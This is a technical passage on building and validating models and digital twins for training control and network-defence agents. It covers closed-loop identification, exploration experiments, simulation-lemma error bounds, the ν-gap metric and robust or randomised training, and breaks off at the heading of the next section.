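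*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) gives the general form of this example and points out that knowing the controller's setting doesn't help. More data of the same kind doesn't help either. In Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a worked example for modelling software, estimates from 8,000 samples are as bad as those from 80.

Changing the controller setting does help. If the operators run the first process for a while with a setting of 0.8 instead of 0.4, the log gives a second equation, $A - 0.8B = 0.6$. The only solution to this and the original equation, $A - 0.4B = 0.8$, is $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$. Physical knowledge can also help. If the engineer knows that water stays in the tank, so that $A = 1$, the original log is enough to find $B$. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that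 what engineers can identify under feedback depends on their prior knowledge and on which inputs they can vary.

Some statistical methods can also give wrong results when the data comes from a system under feedback control. Spectral analysis, which compares the input and output frequency by frequency, can return the inverse of the controller instead of a model of the process. Here it would report that opening the valve by one point lowers the water by 2.5 mm. Linköping University warns that standard subspace identification, the family of methods behind the 12-state SWaT model, is also biased under feedback. Such bias may matter little for detecting attacks while the same controllers keep running, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a new controller would do.

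### Persistent excitation

An input is persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough different ways for the data to distinguish between the candidate models. For the tank, this requires the valve to move partly independently of the level. Least squares can separate $A$ from $B$ only if the following quantity, in which bars denote averages over the log, is greater than zero:

$$D = \overline{y^2}\;\overline{u^2} - \big(\overline{y\,u}\big)^2$$

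With $u = -0.4y$, $D$ is exactly zero. Suppose the engineer adds a small random test signal $r$, so that $u = -0.4y + r$. In a long log, $D$ is then approximately $\overline{y^2}\;\overline{r^2}$, so least squares can estimate both numbers.

The precision depends on the size of the test signal. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disturbance, $s_r$ that of the test signal and $N$ the number of samples, the standard error of $B$ is about

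$$\frac{\sigma}{s_r\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 mm and the engineer wants a standard error of 0.05. With a test signal of 1 percentage point, the experiment takes 400 minutes, or just under seven hours, and raises the standard deviation of the first tank's level from about 1.7 to 1.9 mm. With a test signal of 0.1 percentage points, the disruption is negligible, but the experiment takes four weeks.

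The form of the test signal also matters. In Engee's example, two of the three methods worked with a regular wave, but subspace identification did not. All three worked with a random signal but did poorly when it was weak and the feedback was strong. Adding a test signal is still common. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds an external signal to the feedback and requires the controlled system to remain stable so that the measurements stay bounded.

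Ordinary logs sometimes contain useful variation by accident, such as when operators change a target temperature. Shardt and Huang report that without such changes, closed-loop logs are usable only if the process has a long enough delay or the sampling is fast enough. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) recommends removing long steady stretches before fitting a dynamic model, because they add no information about how the process changes. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) combined several records from a gas turbine into a dataset that was informative enough, although no single record was.

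Nonlinear systems are more demanding because small movements around one setting reveal little about how the system behaves at another. *A novel corrective-source term approach to modeling unknown physics* (2022), which models aluminium production, therefore adds random changes to the control inputs to push the process out of its standard conditions. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) recommends test signals that resemble the model's later use, because errors in the model's form often outweigh errors from noise. If a twin will be used to train an agent, that use includes any action the agent might try.

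### Exploring a data centre within safe limits

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues at Google tested the value of exploration on a working data centre. They wanted to control the dozens of air-handling units that cool a server floor, each with a fan and a water valve. Separate local controllers already ran the units, so the researchers had plenty of logs, but the logs covered too narrow a range of conditions for an accurate model.

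They therefore let the controls wander at random within limits. Every 30 seconds, the program changed each fan speed and valve opening by a random amount $v$:

$$u(t+1) = \max\big(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u(t) + v)\big)$$

The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and a cap on $v$ protected the equipment from sudden changes. If there is no operating history, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

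Three hours of exploration were enough to fit a linear model. The regular floor layout helped because units in similar positions could share parameters. The controller used the model to plan ahead, carried out only the first step, and planned again 30 seconds later.

Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others by running a controller with each for about a day. The second model learned from a week of logs from the local controllers, 56 times as much data as the first. Those controllers kept the air leaving a unit at a fixed difference from the temperature of the incoming water, so the model may have learned this rule instead of the effect of the fans and valves. The third model learned from three hours in which a controller chose whatever its current model predicted to be best, without deliberate exploration.

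The average cost of fan power and water, in the researchers' own units, was 110 with the exploration model, 118 with the week of old logs and 140 with the self-directed controller. These averages include only times when temperatures and pressures were close to their targets. The exploration model also had the lowest cost in each of four combinations of water temperature and server load. The self-directed controller had covered a wider range of inputs than the old logs but still did worst, which suggests that the inputs also need to vary independently of the controller's predictions. The evidence is limited because each model ran for only one day in one building, and the exploration model's cost was only about 7 percent lower than with the old logs.

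The savings over the existing controllers also depend on how they are measured. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a cost reduction of 17.9 percent, but this uses the formula the controller was designed to minimise, which squares the control settings. The same controller saved 6 percent in money, and a version that directly regulated the air in front of the servers saved about 9 percent.

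Learning from logs alone can still improve a controller. The 2026 cooling paper cites energy savings of 14 to 21 percent from an agent trained offline on existing data before it ran in a production data centre. Logs may be enough when past operation varied enough and the new strategy stays close to the old one. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists learning from offline data among the challenges. That paper, by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, describes live trials with energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two sites.

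### Choosing which settings to change

Random exploration wastes time on settings whose effects are already clear. Hammar and Stadler's method, active causal learning, instead chooses each intervention by weighing what it would probably reveal against the disruption it would cause. An intervention means fixing one or more settings for a while, regardless of what the system would normally do with them, and measuring the result.

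The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For a web service, arrows might run from the number of requests and the number of processors to the response time. Hammar and Stadler assume that engineers can draw this graph from the system's architecture. They then estimate a causal function for each variable that other variables affect, such as a formula that calculates response time from the numbers of requests and processors.

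They represent each unknown function by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. At every possible input, it gives a best estimate and a variance that measures the uncertainty. A measurement reduces the variance most at inputs close to the one measured. If the variance is 1 everywhere before an exact measurement at $x_0$, it afterwards becomes

$$1 - k(x, x_0)^2$$

where $k$ expresses how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With Hammar and Stadler's choice of $k$, one measurement reduces the variance by 87 percent at a distance of 0.3, by 27 percent at a distance of 1 and by less than 0.1 percent at a distance of 3. A thousand measurements in one small region would therefore still leave distant inputs almost as uncertain as before.

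The method repeats these steps:

1. Update the Gaussian processes with all the measurements so far.
2. For each possible intervention, simulate what it might reveal and calculate the expected change in the model's error plus the cost of the intervention.
3. Carry out the intervention with the lowest total, wait for the system to settle and take measurements.
4. Restore the previous settings.

If $b$ describes the current uncertainty about the functions, $b'$ the uncertainty after the measurement, $\mathcal{L}$ the expected error and $c(u)$ the cost of intervention $u$, the immediate total in step 2 is

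$$g(b,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b') - \mathcal{L}(b)\big] + c(u)$$

Suppose changing the routing costs 1,000 and should reduce the error by 5,000, while adding a processor costs 3,000 and should reduce it by 6,000. Cost minus error reduction is −4,000 for the routing and −3,000 for the processor, so the program picks the lower total and changes the routing. It also simulates several steps ahead, because the value of an intervention depends on what later measurements would show anyway. In the experiments, it simulates five steps of ordinary monitoring after the first intervention.

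Hammar and Stadler first tried the method on an artificial system in which an outside variable $U$ affects $X$, $X$ affects $Z$, and $Z$ affects $Y$. Without intervention, $U$ varies very little, so the other variables mostly stay in a small part of their ranges. Monitoring alone reduced the error only from about 2,400 to about 2,345 after 30 samples, while with chosen interventions the error was 147 after the same number. Choosing each intervention took about 12 seconds of computing. Looking further ahead when choosing took up to five minutes and reduced the error only to 142.

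### A web service with two applications

The researchers then applied the method to two real applications that share a small cluster of machines on a testbed at KTH. One is an electronic bookstore with a database, and the other performs heavy calculations. The program can change the number of requests, the share of requests it blocks, the route requests take and the number of processors on two machines.

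In the normal configuration, the program blocks nothing, splits the requests evenly between two routes and gives each of the two machines one processor. The bookstore receives 4 requests a second and the calculation service 15. Passive monitoring in this configuration can't show what a second processor would do.

Hammar and Stadler measured each model's error against a reference dataset. To build it, they ran the system through many configurations over several days and collected over 30,000 samples for each variable. Monitoring reduced the error from about 2.8 million to 2.77 million, while chosen interventions reduced it to 84,000.

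In another experiment, the researchers started the bookstore in the background after ten steps, which slowed the calculation service. The program kept only the ten most recent samples, so it soon discarded old data. Its error rose at first, but ten steps later its estimate was close to the new behaviour.

The gap between monitoring and intervention is convincing, but it depends partly on how the researchers measure error. They count mistakes across the whole operating region, including settings the system may never use. An operator who only wants to forecast response times under the present settings would gain much less from intervention. The experiments also compare the method only with monitoring, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing interventions carefully and how much a random search, like the one in Google's data centre, would have achieved.

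The claim of low disruption rests on costs that Hammar and Stadler set by hand. Monitoring costs 1, changing a route 1,000, changing the share of blocked requests 2,000, and changing the processors or the load 3,000. The method's total reduction in error is valued at about 900 times the highest of these costs. With these values, almost any informative intervention is worth making, so the results are weak evidence about systems where experiments are very costly. An operator who assigned a much higher cost to slow responses would get fewer interventions and a less accurate model.

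The method's assumptions also limit its use in security. It measures the system only after the effects of a change have settled, so it does not capture how quickly they spread. A defender often needs to act before an attack has finished. The method also assumes the causal graph is fixed and known, but an intruder can create new connections. For example, malware that passes data from the bookstore to the calculation service would add an arrow to the graph that is not in any architecture diagram.

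### Traces recorded under another strategy

When experiments on a live system are too expensive, researchers often replay a recording, or trace, in place of everything outside the part they are simulating. This works only if the outside would have behaved the same way under the new strategy being tested, as with the boundary of an emulated network.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in video streaming. A streaming program downloads a video in short chunks and chooses the quality of each. Many simulators replay the download speeds recorded in earlier sessions and assume that a new program would have had the same speeds. But those speeds depend on the old program's choices as well as the network, because a connection takes time to reach full speed. A program that chooses small, low-quality chunks may record lower speeds than one that chooses larger chunks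 on the same line.

CausalSim separates the two with data from a randomised trial, in which chance determines which program each viewer gets. The groups then have, on average, equally good connections, so any systematic difference in their speeds comes from the programs. In the simplest version, the recorded speed is $m = \alpha_a u$, where $u$ is the hidden quality of the connection and $\alpha_a$ depends on the choice $a$. If one program always picks small chunks and another always picks large ones, then

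$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{large}}}{\alpha_{\text{small}}} \approx \frac{\text{average speed in the large-chunk group}}{\text{average speed in the small-chunk group}}$$

Suppose the average speed is 6 Mbit/s with large chunks and 4 Mbit/s with small ones. A viewer who got 3 Mbit/s with small chunks would then have got about 4.5 Mbit/s with large ones. At that speed, a large chunk of 9 Mbit would take two seconds to arrive, but a simulator that replays the recorded 3 Mbit/s predicts three. If the viewer has 2.5 seconds of video in reserve, the simulator predicts a pause that would not happen.

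The full method uses neural networks to estimate the hidden network conditions. One extracts the conditions from the trace, and another uses them to predict which program produced the trace. Training continues until the predictions are no better than chance, because properly extracted conditions should contain no information about the program.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 sessions from Puffer, a public streaming service for research. They withheld one program's data and predicted how often its viewers' videos would pause. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2 to 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for a simulator that replayed the recorded speeds and 29 to 187 percent for a neural network without the causal correction. In a separate test, they predicted the distribution of how much video viewers had buffered. CausalSim's average error was 61 percent lower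 than the uncorrected network's. The network did slightly better in about 30 percent of comparisons, where the old and new programs made similar choices.

A live trial gave stronger evidence. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to find better settings for a streaming program and deployed one version on Puffer. In the trial, this version paused 0.7 times as often as a rival program. The replay simulator had predicted 1.34 times as often. CausalSim's prediction, about 0.63 times as often, was closer, although Puffer's viewers and networks had changed by the time of the trial.

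The correction works only if the hidden conditions do not depend on the strategy. A viewer's choice of video quality does not change the capacity of the line, but Alomar and colleagues acknowledge that a change of network route would, and the method would then fail. It would also fail in network defence, because intruders adapt to the defences they meet. CausalSim could not use logs from behind a strict firewall to predict what intruders would do without the firewall.

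### Where attack data come from

Real attack data are scarce as well as biased. Suppose a company suffers one serious intrusion a year and each lasts an hour. Of the roughly one million half-minute intervals in a year of its logs, only 120 would have an intruder present. Collecting 10,000 such intervals would take 83 years, and each year's data would come from a single intruder. Any unnoticed intrusion would also appear in the logs as normal operation.

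The existing defence also keeps some of the most useful cases out of the log. If it always blocks traffic once the estimated probability of an intrusion passes 75 percent, the log has no examples of waiting above that threshold, so an agent that needs to compare the two actions there has data only on blocking.

Experiments could in principle fill these gaps, but they risk more serious harm than a slow web page. Companies hire testers to break into their live systems, usually for a limited time and under rules that forbid serious damage. Such tests can't supply thousands of repeated attacks, and they leave out destructive steps such as wiping a database or overfilling a tank. A randomised trial like Puffer's would need to assign different defences to many real intrusions and let some of those intrusions succeed.

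Researchers therefore stage the attacks in the replica, where they could also use active causal learning to try any defensive setting without harming anyone. But few attacks occur on the live network, so there is little real data to check the resulting model against.

A partial remedy is to take the data on normal operation from the live network and only the attack data from the twin. This corrects errors in the twin's background noise, but the two datasets may be inconsistent with each other. In the earlier invented example, high alert counts occur in 2 percent of normal intervals in the twin, 6 percent of normal intervals on the live network and 10 percent of intrusion intervals in the twin. A designer who combines the last two figures would treat a high count as 1.7 times as likely during an intrusion as during normal operation.

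The live network's extra noise would probably continue during an attack, though. If noise and intruder set off high counts independently, the rate of high counts during a live intrusion would be about 14 percent, 2.3 times the rate in normal operation. The combined model would then react too weakly to real intrusions. The designer could adjust for this only by assuming how noise and attacks interact, and testing that assumption requires recordings of attacks on the live network.

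## How model error becomes agent error

No identified model matches its target system exactly, so engineers need to know how much error an agent can tolerate. Reinforcement learning theory bounds the difference between an agent's score in a model and its score in the real system. For most security models this bound is too loose to be useful, because it allows for the worst possible kind of error. In practice, an agent may tolerate a large error in one part of a model but fail because of a small error in another.

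### The misspecification bound

Hammar states the limit for CSLE. Let $f$ be the transition function of the target system and $\tilde f$ that of the model, and let $a$ stand for the actions of both defender and attacker. Suppose that in every state and for every choice of actions, the differences between the two functions add up to at most $\alpha$ over all possible next states:

$$\sum_{s'} \big| f(s' \mid s, a) - \tilde f(s' \mid s, a) \big| \le \alpha$$

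Let $J_\pi(s)$ be the value of strategy $\pi$ in the target system, meaning the discounted reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards, and let $\tilde J_\pi(s)$ be its value in the model. If no single reward or penalty is larger than $\beta$, then

$$\big| J_\pi(s) - \tilde J_\pi(s) \big| \le \frac{\alpha\gamma\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof compares one step in the two systems. The immediate reward is the same in both, so any difference comes from what follows. Let $D$ be the largest difference in value at any state. If both systems move to the same next state, their values from there can differ by up to $D$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma D$. The systems may also move to different states. No state is worth more than $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so probabilities that are wrong by $\alpha$ in total add at most $\gamma\alpha\beta/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

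$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma\alpha\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

and solving for $D$ gives the bound.

The argument goes back to the simulation lemma in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They wanted to prove that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in an unknown environment within a reasonable number of steps. The lemma let them calculate how often the agent must visit a state before it can rely on its model there.

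Kearns and Singh assumed that the agent can see the state, and the CSLE proof relies on the same assumption. In flow control, the defender sees only alert counts, so an error in the observation function $z$ can change what the defender does even if $\alpha$ is zero. The proof still works if each observation is treated as part of the next state, but $\alpha$ must then include the error in $z$. In the earlier example, high alert counts occurred in 2 percent of normal intervals in the twin and 6 percent on the live network. That difference alone adds 0.08 to $\alpha$, with 0.04 from high counts and 0.04 from all other counts.

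### How much accuracy the bound demands

The CSLE experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that $\beta = 1$, the value of any strategy lies between −100 and 100. The largest possible difference between two values is then 200. When a step has only two possible outcomes, $\alpha$ is twice the error in either probability:

| Error in the probability | $\alpha$ | Difference in value the bound allows |
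|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 792 |

A model with an intrusion probability of 1.5 percent per step instead of 1 percent has an $\alpha$ of 0.01. The bound then allows a difference of 99, about half the full range. In the last row it allows more than the full range, so it gives no information.

To guarantee a difference of at most 1, the model's probability must be within 0.00005 of the true value. Estimating a 1 percent probability that precisely, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 15 million independent steps. At 30 seconds a step, collecting them would take more than 14 years for one state and one choice of actions. With 10,500 steps, half the size of the flow-control dataset, the margin of error is about 0.002 and the bound on the difference is about 38.

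The discount factor has a large effect on the possible error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this error grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is 10 steps instead of 100, and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows a difference of only 0.9 on a range of 20. But a defender with such a short horizon would give almost no weight to damage an intruder does an hour later.

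A better proof improves the numbers only a little. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual argument adds a fresh error of $\alpha$ at every step, until the model has misplaced more probability than exists. They instead track how much the two systems still have in common. After $t$ steps, the probabilities of the possible states overlap by at least $(1-\alpha/2)^t$. For rewards between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, their result becomes

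$$\big| J_\pi(s) - \tilde J_\pi(s) \big| \le 2\beta\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha/2)}\right)$$

With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, this gives 66 instead of 99. For very small errors, the two formulas nearly agree, so guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 still requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0001.

Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be improved without more assumptions, because they found a pair of systems that reaches it. In a security version of this example, a server always stays healthy and earns 1 point per step, but its model gives it a 0.5 percent chance per step of a permanent compromise, which costs 1 point per step from then on. The server is worth 100 points in reality and 34 in the model. Many security models contain such one-way changes. In flow control, for instance, an intrusion lasts until the defender has taken its final measure.

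The bound is also hard to apply because $\alpha$ must cover every state and action, including untried ones. A second version of the lemma in the survey uses the average error under the strategy that collected the data. It adds a term for how much the new strategy differs from the old one, so the guarantee weakens as that difference grows.

Hammar suggests estimating $\alpha$ by comparing the model's simulated runs with runs in the emulated twin. This estimate covers only the transfer from model to twin. The $\alpha$ between the model and the live system can be as large as this $\alpha$ plus the $\alpha$ between the twin and the live system. The CSLE experiments do not measure the second one.

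### Choosing a strategy and predicting its score

An agent that trains in a model picks the strategy with the highest estimated value there. Lobel and Parr show that this strategy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound on the error in a single strategy's estimated value, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best strategy and too high for the chosen one. In the worst case, choosing a strategy therefore requires a more accurate model than predicting its score does.

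In Hammar's flow control experiment, by contrast, strategies learned with a wrong model parameter performed almost equally well in the twin, on average over five evaluations. The parameter was $p$, the chance that an intrusion begins in a given step, which Hammar held at 0.01 in the twin and set to other values in the training model. Even small errors in $p$ did noticeably change the performance that the model predicted.

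The structure of the problem explains much of this result. Suppose the model uses a $p$ of 0.02, double the true value. Without discounting, the predicted score for a defender that earns 1 point per step until an intrusion begins is about 50 points instead of 100. But doubling $p$ only roughly doubles the odds of an intrusion in the defender's belief. A single high alert count in the earlier example multiplies those odds by five, so the error in $p$ has less effect than one high count. A defender that starts with a belief of 0.10 reaches 0.78 instead of 0.76 after two high counts, and a rule that blocks traffic above 0.75 acts at the same moment in both cases.

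An error in the observation function is more serious because it compounds with every observation, as the earlier example showed. Hammar's test varied only $p$, so it is good evidence about that parameter but little evidence about errors in $z$. Repeating the test for every parameter would show engineers which ones affect the strategy and deserve more measurement.

Choosing the best strategy is easier than predicting its exact score when the model's errors affect all strategies alike. If every score is 50 points too low, the ranking stays the same. Choosing is harder when the errors favour particular actions, as in the wastewater twin that wrongly classed most of the unsafe low-air settings as safe.

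The required accuracy also depends on how finely the agent must distinguish between its options. *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (Borges, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared a twin of a radio link with real hardware. A robot carried a receiver around a table while the twin traced radio paths through a virtual copy of the room to rank 64 possible beam directions. The twin was better at finding the best 32 beams than the best 16, and Borges and colleagues conclude that making a shortlist requires less fidelity than picking the single best beam. This is plausible, but part of the difference is due to chance, because a random guess would get 50 percent of the best 32 right and only 25 percent of the best 16.

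Engineers can sometimes drop a whole component. In *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins*, Arrieta (2021) replaced the simulated radar of a self-driving car with a simple rule that reads the positions of other vehicles directly. A test of 52 simulated seconds then took 23 seconds to run instead of 239, and the car followed almost the same path. The test covered a single scenario with one other vehicle. The rule also leaves out radar errors, so the faster twin cannot test how the car behaves when its radar misses something.

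### Why matching outputs is the wrong target under feedback

Engineers usually check a model by giving it the same inputs as the real system and comparing the outputs. But when an agent uses the model, each action affects the next observation, which affects the next action. This feedback can magnify a small model error or make a large one harmless. The control textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) gives a pair of examples for each case.

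Control engineers describe a linear system by its transfer function, a formula in a variable $s$ that determines the output for any input. The first system in both pairs is

$$P_1(s) = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 100u$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. If the input stays at 1, the output rises smoothly towards 100 and covers 63 percent of the distance in the first second. The second system adds two short lags of 0.025 seconds each, such as a sensor and a valve might cause:

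$$P_2(s) = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$$

One system's output lags the other's by about 0.05 seconds, and the two outputs never differ by more than 4.5. The curves look almost the same on a graph, and an engineer might well accept either system as a model of the other.

Unit feedback sets the input to the difference between a desired value $r$ and the output, $u = r - y$. With this feedback, the first system settles at 99 percent of the desired value within a few hundredths of a second, but the second becomes unstable. Its output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second. The controller reacts so strongly that the first system responds in about 0.01 seconds. In the second system, each correction takes effect some 0.05 seconds late, so the controller keeps pushing after the output has passed its target. With a factor of 80 instead of 100 in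 both formulas, the second system would also be stable.

The other pair compares $P_1$ with

$$P_3(s) = \frac{100}{s-1}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y + 100u$$

With a constant input of 1, the first output is near 99 after five seconds, while the second has reached about 14,700 and keeps growing. Under unit feedback, however, the equations become

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -101y + 100r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -99y + 100r$$

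The two outputs settle at 0.99 and 1.01 times the desired value, at speeds within about 2 percent of each other. The feedback is so strong that it hardly matters whether the system would drift back or run away without it. In *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, Dahleh and Verghese give this tolerance of uncertainty as an important reason to use feedback, since mathematical models of a plant are almost never perfect.

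The ν-gap metric, which the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in the 1990s, measures the difference between two systems as it matters under feedback. It ranges from 0 to 1. For systems with one input and one output, it is

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|P_1(i\omega) - P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2}\;\sqrt{1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2}}$$

where $P(i\omega)$ describes how a system responds to a regular wave of frequency $\omega$. This formula applies if the systems pass a further test that concerns their unstable behaviour, as both pairs do. Otherwise the gap is 1. The denominator is large at frequencies where both systems respond strongly, so differences there count for little.

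The gap is 0.89 between $P_1$ and $P_2$, and 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_3$. Engineers can compare these figures with a controller's stability margin, which also lies between 0 and 1. If a controller's margin on one system is greater than the gap to another, it is certain to stabilise both. Unit feedback has a margin of 0.71 on $P_1$, so an engineer who knew only $P_1$ and the gaps could be sure that it would stabilise $P_3$, but could not be sure about $P_2$.

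The metric applies to linear systems, and calculating it requires a good estimate of the real system as well as the model. In network defence, the system is rarely linear and a good estimate of it is rarely available. Delay still matters there, though. In the KTH model of an industrial network, every defensive action takes effect at once. On a real network, an agent trained in that model might reset a component again before the first reset has had time to work, and the faster the agent reacts, the more the delay matters.

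### Errors that change the value

For a decision problem, lecture notes by Jamieson give an exact form of the simulation lemma. In the notation used here, a model's error in state $s$ matters to a strategy only through

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big( f(s' \mid s, a) - \tilde f(s' \mid s, a) \big)\, J_\pi(s')$$

The total difference in value is the discounted sum of these terms over the states that the strategy visits in the model. A term is zero if the model's only error is in how it divides probability between two next states of equal value, however large that error is.

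Suppose an intruder attacks one of two identical servers, A and B, with equal probability, but in the model the intruder always attacks A. Then $\alpha$ is 1, and the bound allows the predicted and true values to differ by 9,900, although their range is only 200. Yet for a strategy that guards both servers equally, the model's prediction is exact.

Two models are value-equivalent for a set of strategies if every strategy in the set has the same value in both. The choice of strategies matters. An agent that trains in the model with the two servers will learn to guard only A, since B is never attacked there. The model gets the value of this strategy badly wrong, because half of the real attacks hit B. A model used for training therefore has to give the right value for any strategy the agent might try during training, not just the sensible ones its designers have in mind.

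Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, rank several requirements for how closely a simulator must match the real system. The strictest is that whole sequences of events have the right probabilities under every strategy, which they describe as the ideal of a digital twin. Matching the value of every strategy is a weaker requirement. Matching only the value of the best strategy is the weakest, since two systems can have the same best value but require different actions to reach it.

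A model with limited capacity arguably shouldn't aim for the strictest requirement. For example, a room might contain a television showing static that has no effect on the agent's task. A simulator without the static fails to reproduce the sequence of observations but still gives every strategy its correct value. A simulator that has to imitate the static may become less accurate about the things that do affect the task.

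But value depends on the reward function. If the reward ignores disruption to ordinary users, a value-equivalent model can be completely wrong about those users. An agent could still learn the best strategy for that reward, but nobody could use the model to find out how many people the strategy locks out. People can use a model that gets the sequences right to measure such effects later, because it gives the correct result for any reward function. Value equivalence is therefore a risky aim for a twin used in testing, though it is reasonable for a model used in training.

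### A strong learner looks for the model's mistakes

The two-server example also shows how training makes model errors worse. The learner compares many strategies and keeps whichever scores best in the model. A strategy can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its performance, and the learner cannot distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a set of strategies are all equally good, and the model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. With ten strategies, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. With a thousand, it will be about 16 points too high. Searching more strategies makes the top score more inflated, even though the model is no less accurate. If the strategies also differ in quality, the learner may choose a poor one that the model overrates over a good one.

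This may be another reason Hammar's flow-control strategies still worked well with a wrong $p$. They consist of at most three thresholds, which leaves little room to exploit the model compared with a neural network that has thousands of parameters.

Average accuracy offers little protection. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99 percent accurate and still get one crucial step wrong, and an agent can learn to return to that step again and again. They treat building a simulator as a game in which an opponent looks for the strategy whose value the simulator misjudges most:

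$$\min_{\tilde f}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big| J_\pi - \tilde J_\pi \big|$$

Searching for that strategy directly would be slow. Dann and colleagues instead train a second agent in the original environment and reward it for reaching states where the simulator predicts the next step badly. They prove that the simulator's error for any strategy is at most a constant times the best score this agent can achieve. They collect new data wherever the second agent goes, use it to update the simulator, and repeat.

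One of their examples is a flat area divided by a wall with a small gap, where a strong wind pushes the agent downwards. Every successful route must pass through the gap, but data from random movement rarely include it, so the first simulator gets the wind there wrong. The error-seeking method concentrates on the gap, and after a few rounds the simulator predicts the wind well.

In five harder control tasks, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 compared with ordinary training. In one of them, a swinging pendulum, the average error rose by almost 40 percent while the error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half, so an engineer who compared the two simulators by average accuracy would have picked the less useful one.

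Dann and colleagues then trained new agents entirely inside learned simulators, on four standard tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Back in the original environments, agents trained in ordinary simulators failed at three of the four tasks, while those trained in the new simulators came close to the best possible score on all four. The original environments were themselves physics simulators, so the experiment didn't test transfer to a real machine. The two methods also gathered their data differently, with the ordinary simulator learning from an agent that pursued the task's reward, so part of the improvement may come from more varied data.

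Few operators would let a program steer a live plant's equipment towards states that nobody can predict. Doing this in an emulated twin would be harmless but slow. Each simulator in the four tasks needed a million steps, which would take a single twin nearly a year at 30 seconds a step. The search would also find only differences between the model and the twin.

### Training on many models at once

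A less demanding way to deal with model error is parameter randomisation, often called domain randomisation. At the start of each training run, the program draws values for the uncertain parameters at random from a plausible range, and the agent learns a strategy that does well on average. The agent therefore gains less from exploiting an error that appears in only some of the runs.

The earlier example of alert counts shows both the benefit and the drawback. On the quiet network, where 2 percent of normal intervals have high counts, the defender should block traffic after two high counts in a row. On the noisy network, where 6 percent do, it should block after six. If the defender doesn't know which network it is on, a simple compromise is to assume 4 percent and block after four.

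On the noisy network, two high counts in a row occur about ten times a day without an intruder, and four in a row about once a month, so the compromise removes nearly all the false alarms. But it also makes the defender slower to stop an intruder on the quiet network. The defender needs at least two minutes instead of one, and usually far longer, because only 10 percent of intervals during an intrusion have high counts. A defender with a memory could avoid some of this delay by estimating the rate of false alerts as it runs, but this takes time, and it may mistake a patient intruder for background noise.

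Robust training prepares for the worst case instead of the average. It looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed value over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\; J_\pi(m)$$

If false alarms are the main concern, the worst case is the noisy network, so the defender will wait for six high counts on every network. An intruder on the quiet network then has at least three minutes, and usually far more. A wider set of models makes the agent give up more performance on the system it will meet, but if the set is too narrow, the guarantee may not cover that system. Dann and colleagues point out that most robust methods need this set in advance, which is a problem when the model comes from data and its error is unknown.

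One way to estimate the uncertainty from the data is to train an ensemble, several models fitted to the same records, and treat their disagreement as a warning. But the models can agree and still be wrong about the live network, for example if they were all trained on data from a twin with too little background noise.

Another remedy is pessimism, which penalises the agent for moving away from states and actions that the data cover well. Kearns and Singh's algorithm contains an early form of this. It replaces all the states that the agent has not visited often enough with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave, so a strategy that seeks reward stays where the model is reliable. The algorithm also solves a second version of the model, in which only the unknown state gives reward, and uses the resulting strategy to explore. A defender that trains only on old logs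 can use only the first version. Pessimism then keeps it close to what past defenders did, so it may never discover a better response that none of them tried.

Randomisation works best against errors that designers can identify. In the Lincoln Laboratory data, for example, the time-to-live counter revealed the attacks, and drawing it at random for every packet would have removed the clue. But randomisation can only vary what the model already contains. In the KTH model, packet counts depend only on the attacker's action, so the agent could not learn from any range of parameters that its own resets also cause traffic.

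## What happens when trained agents are moved

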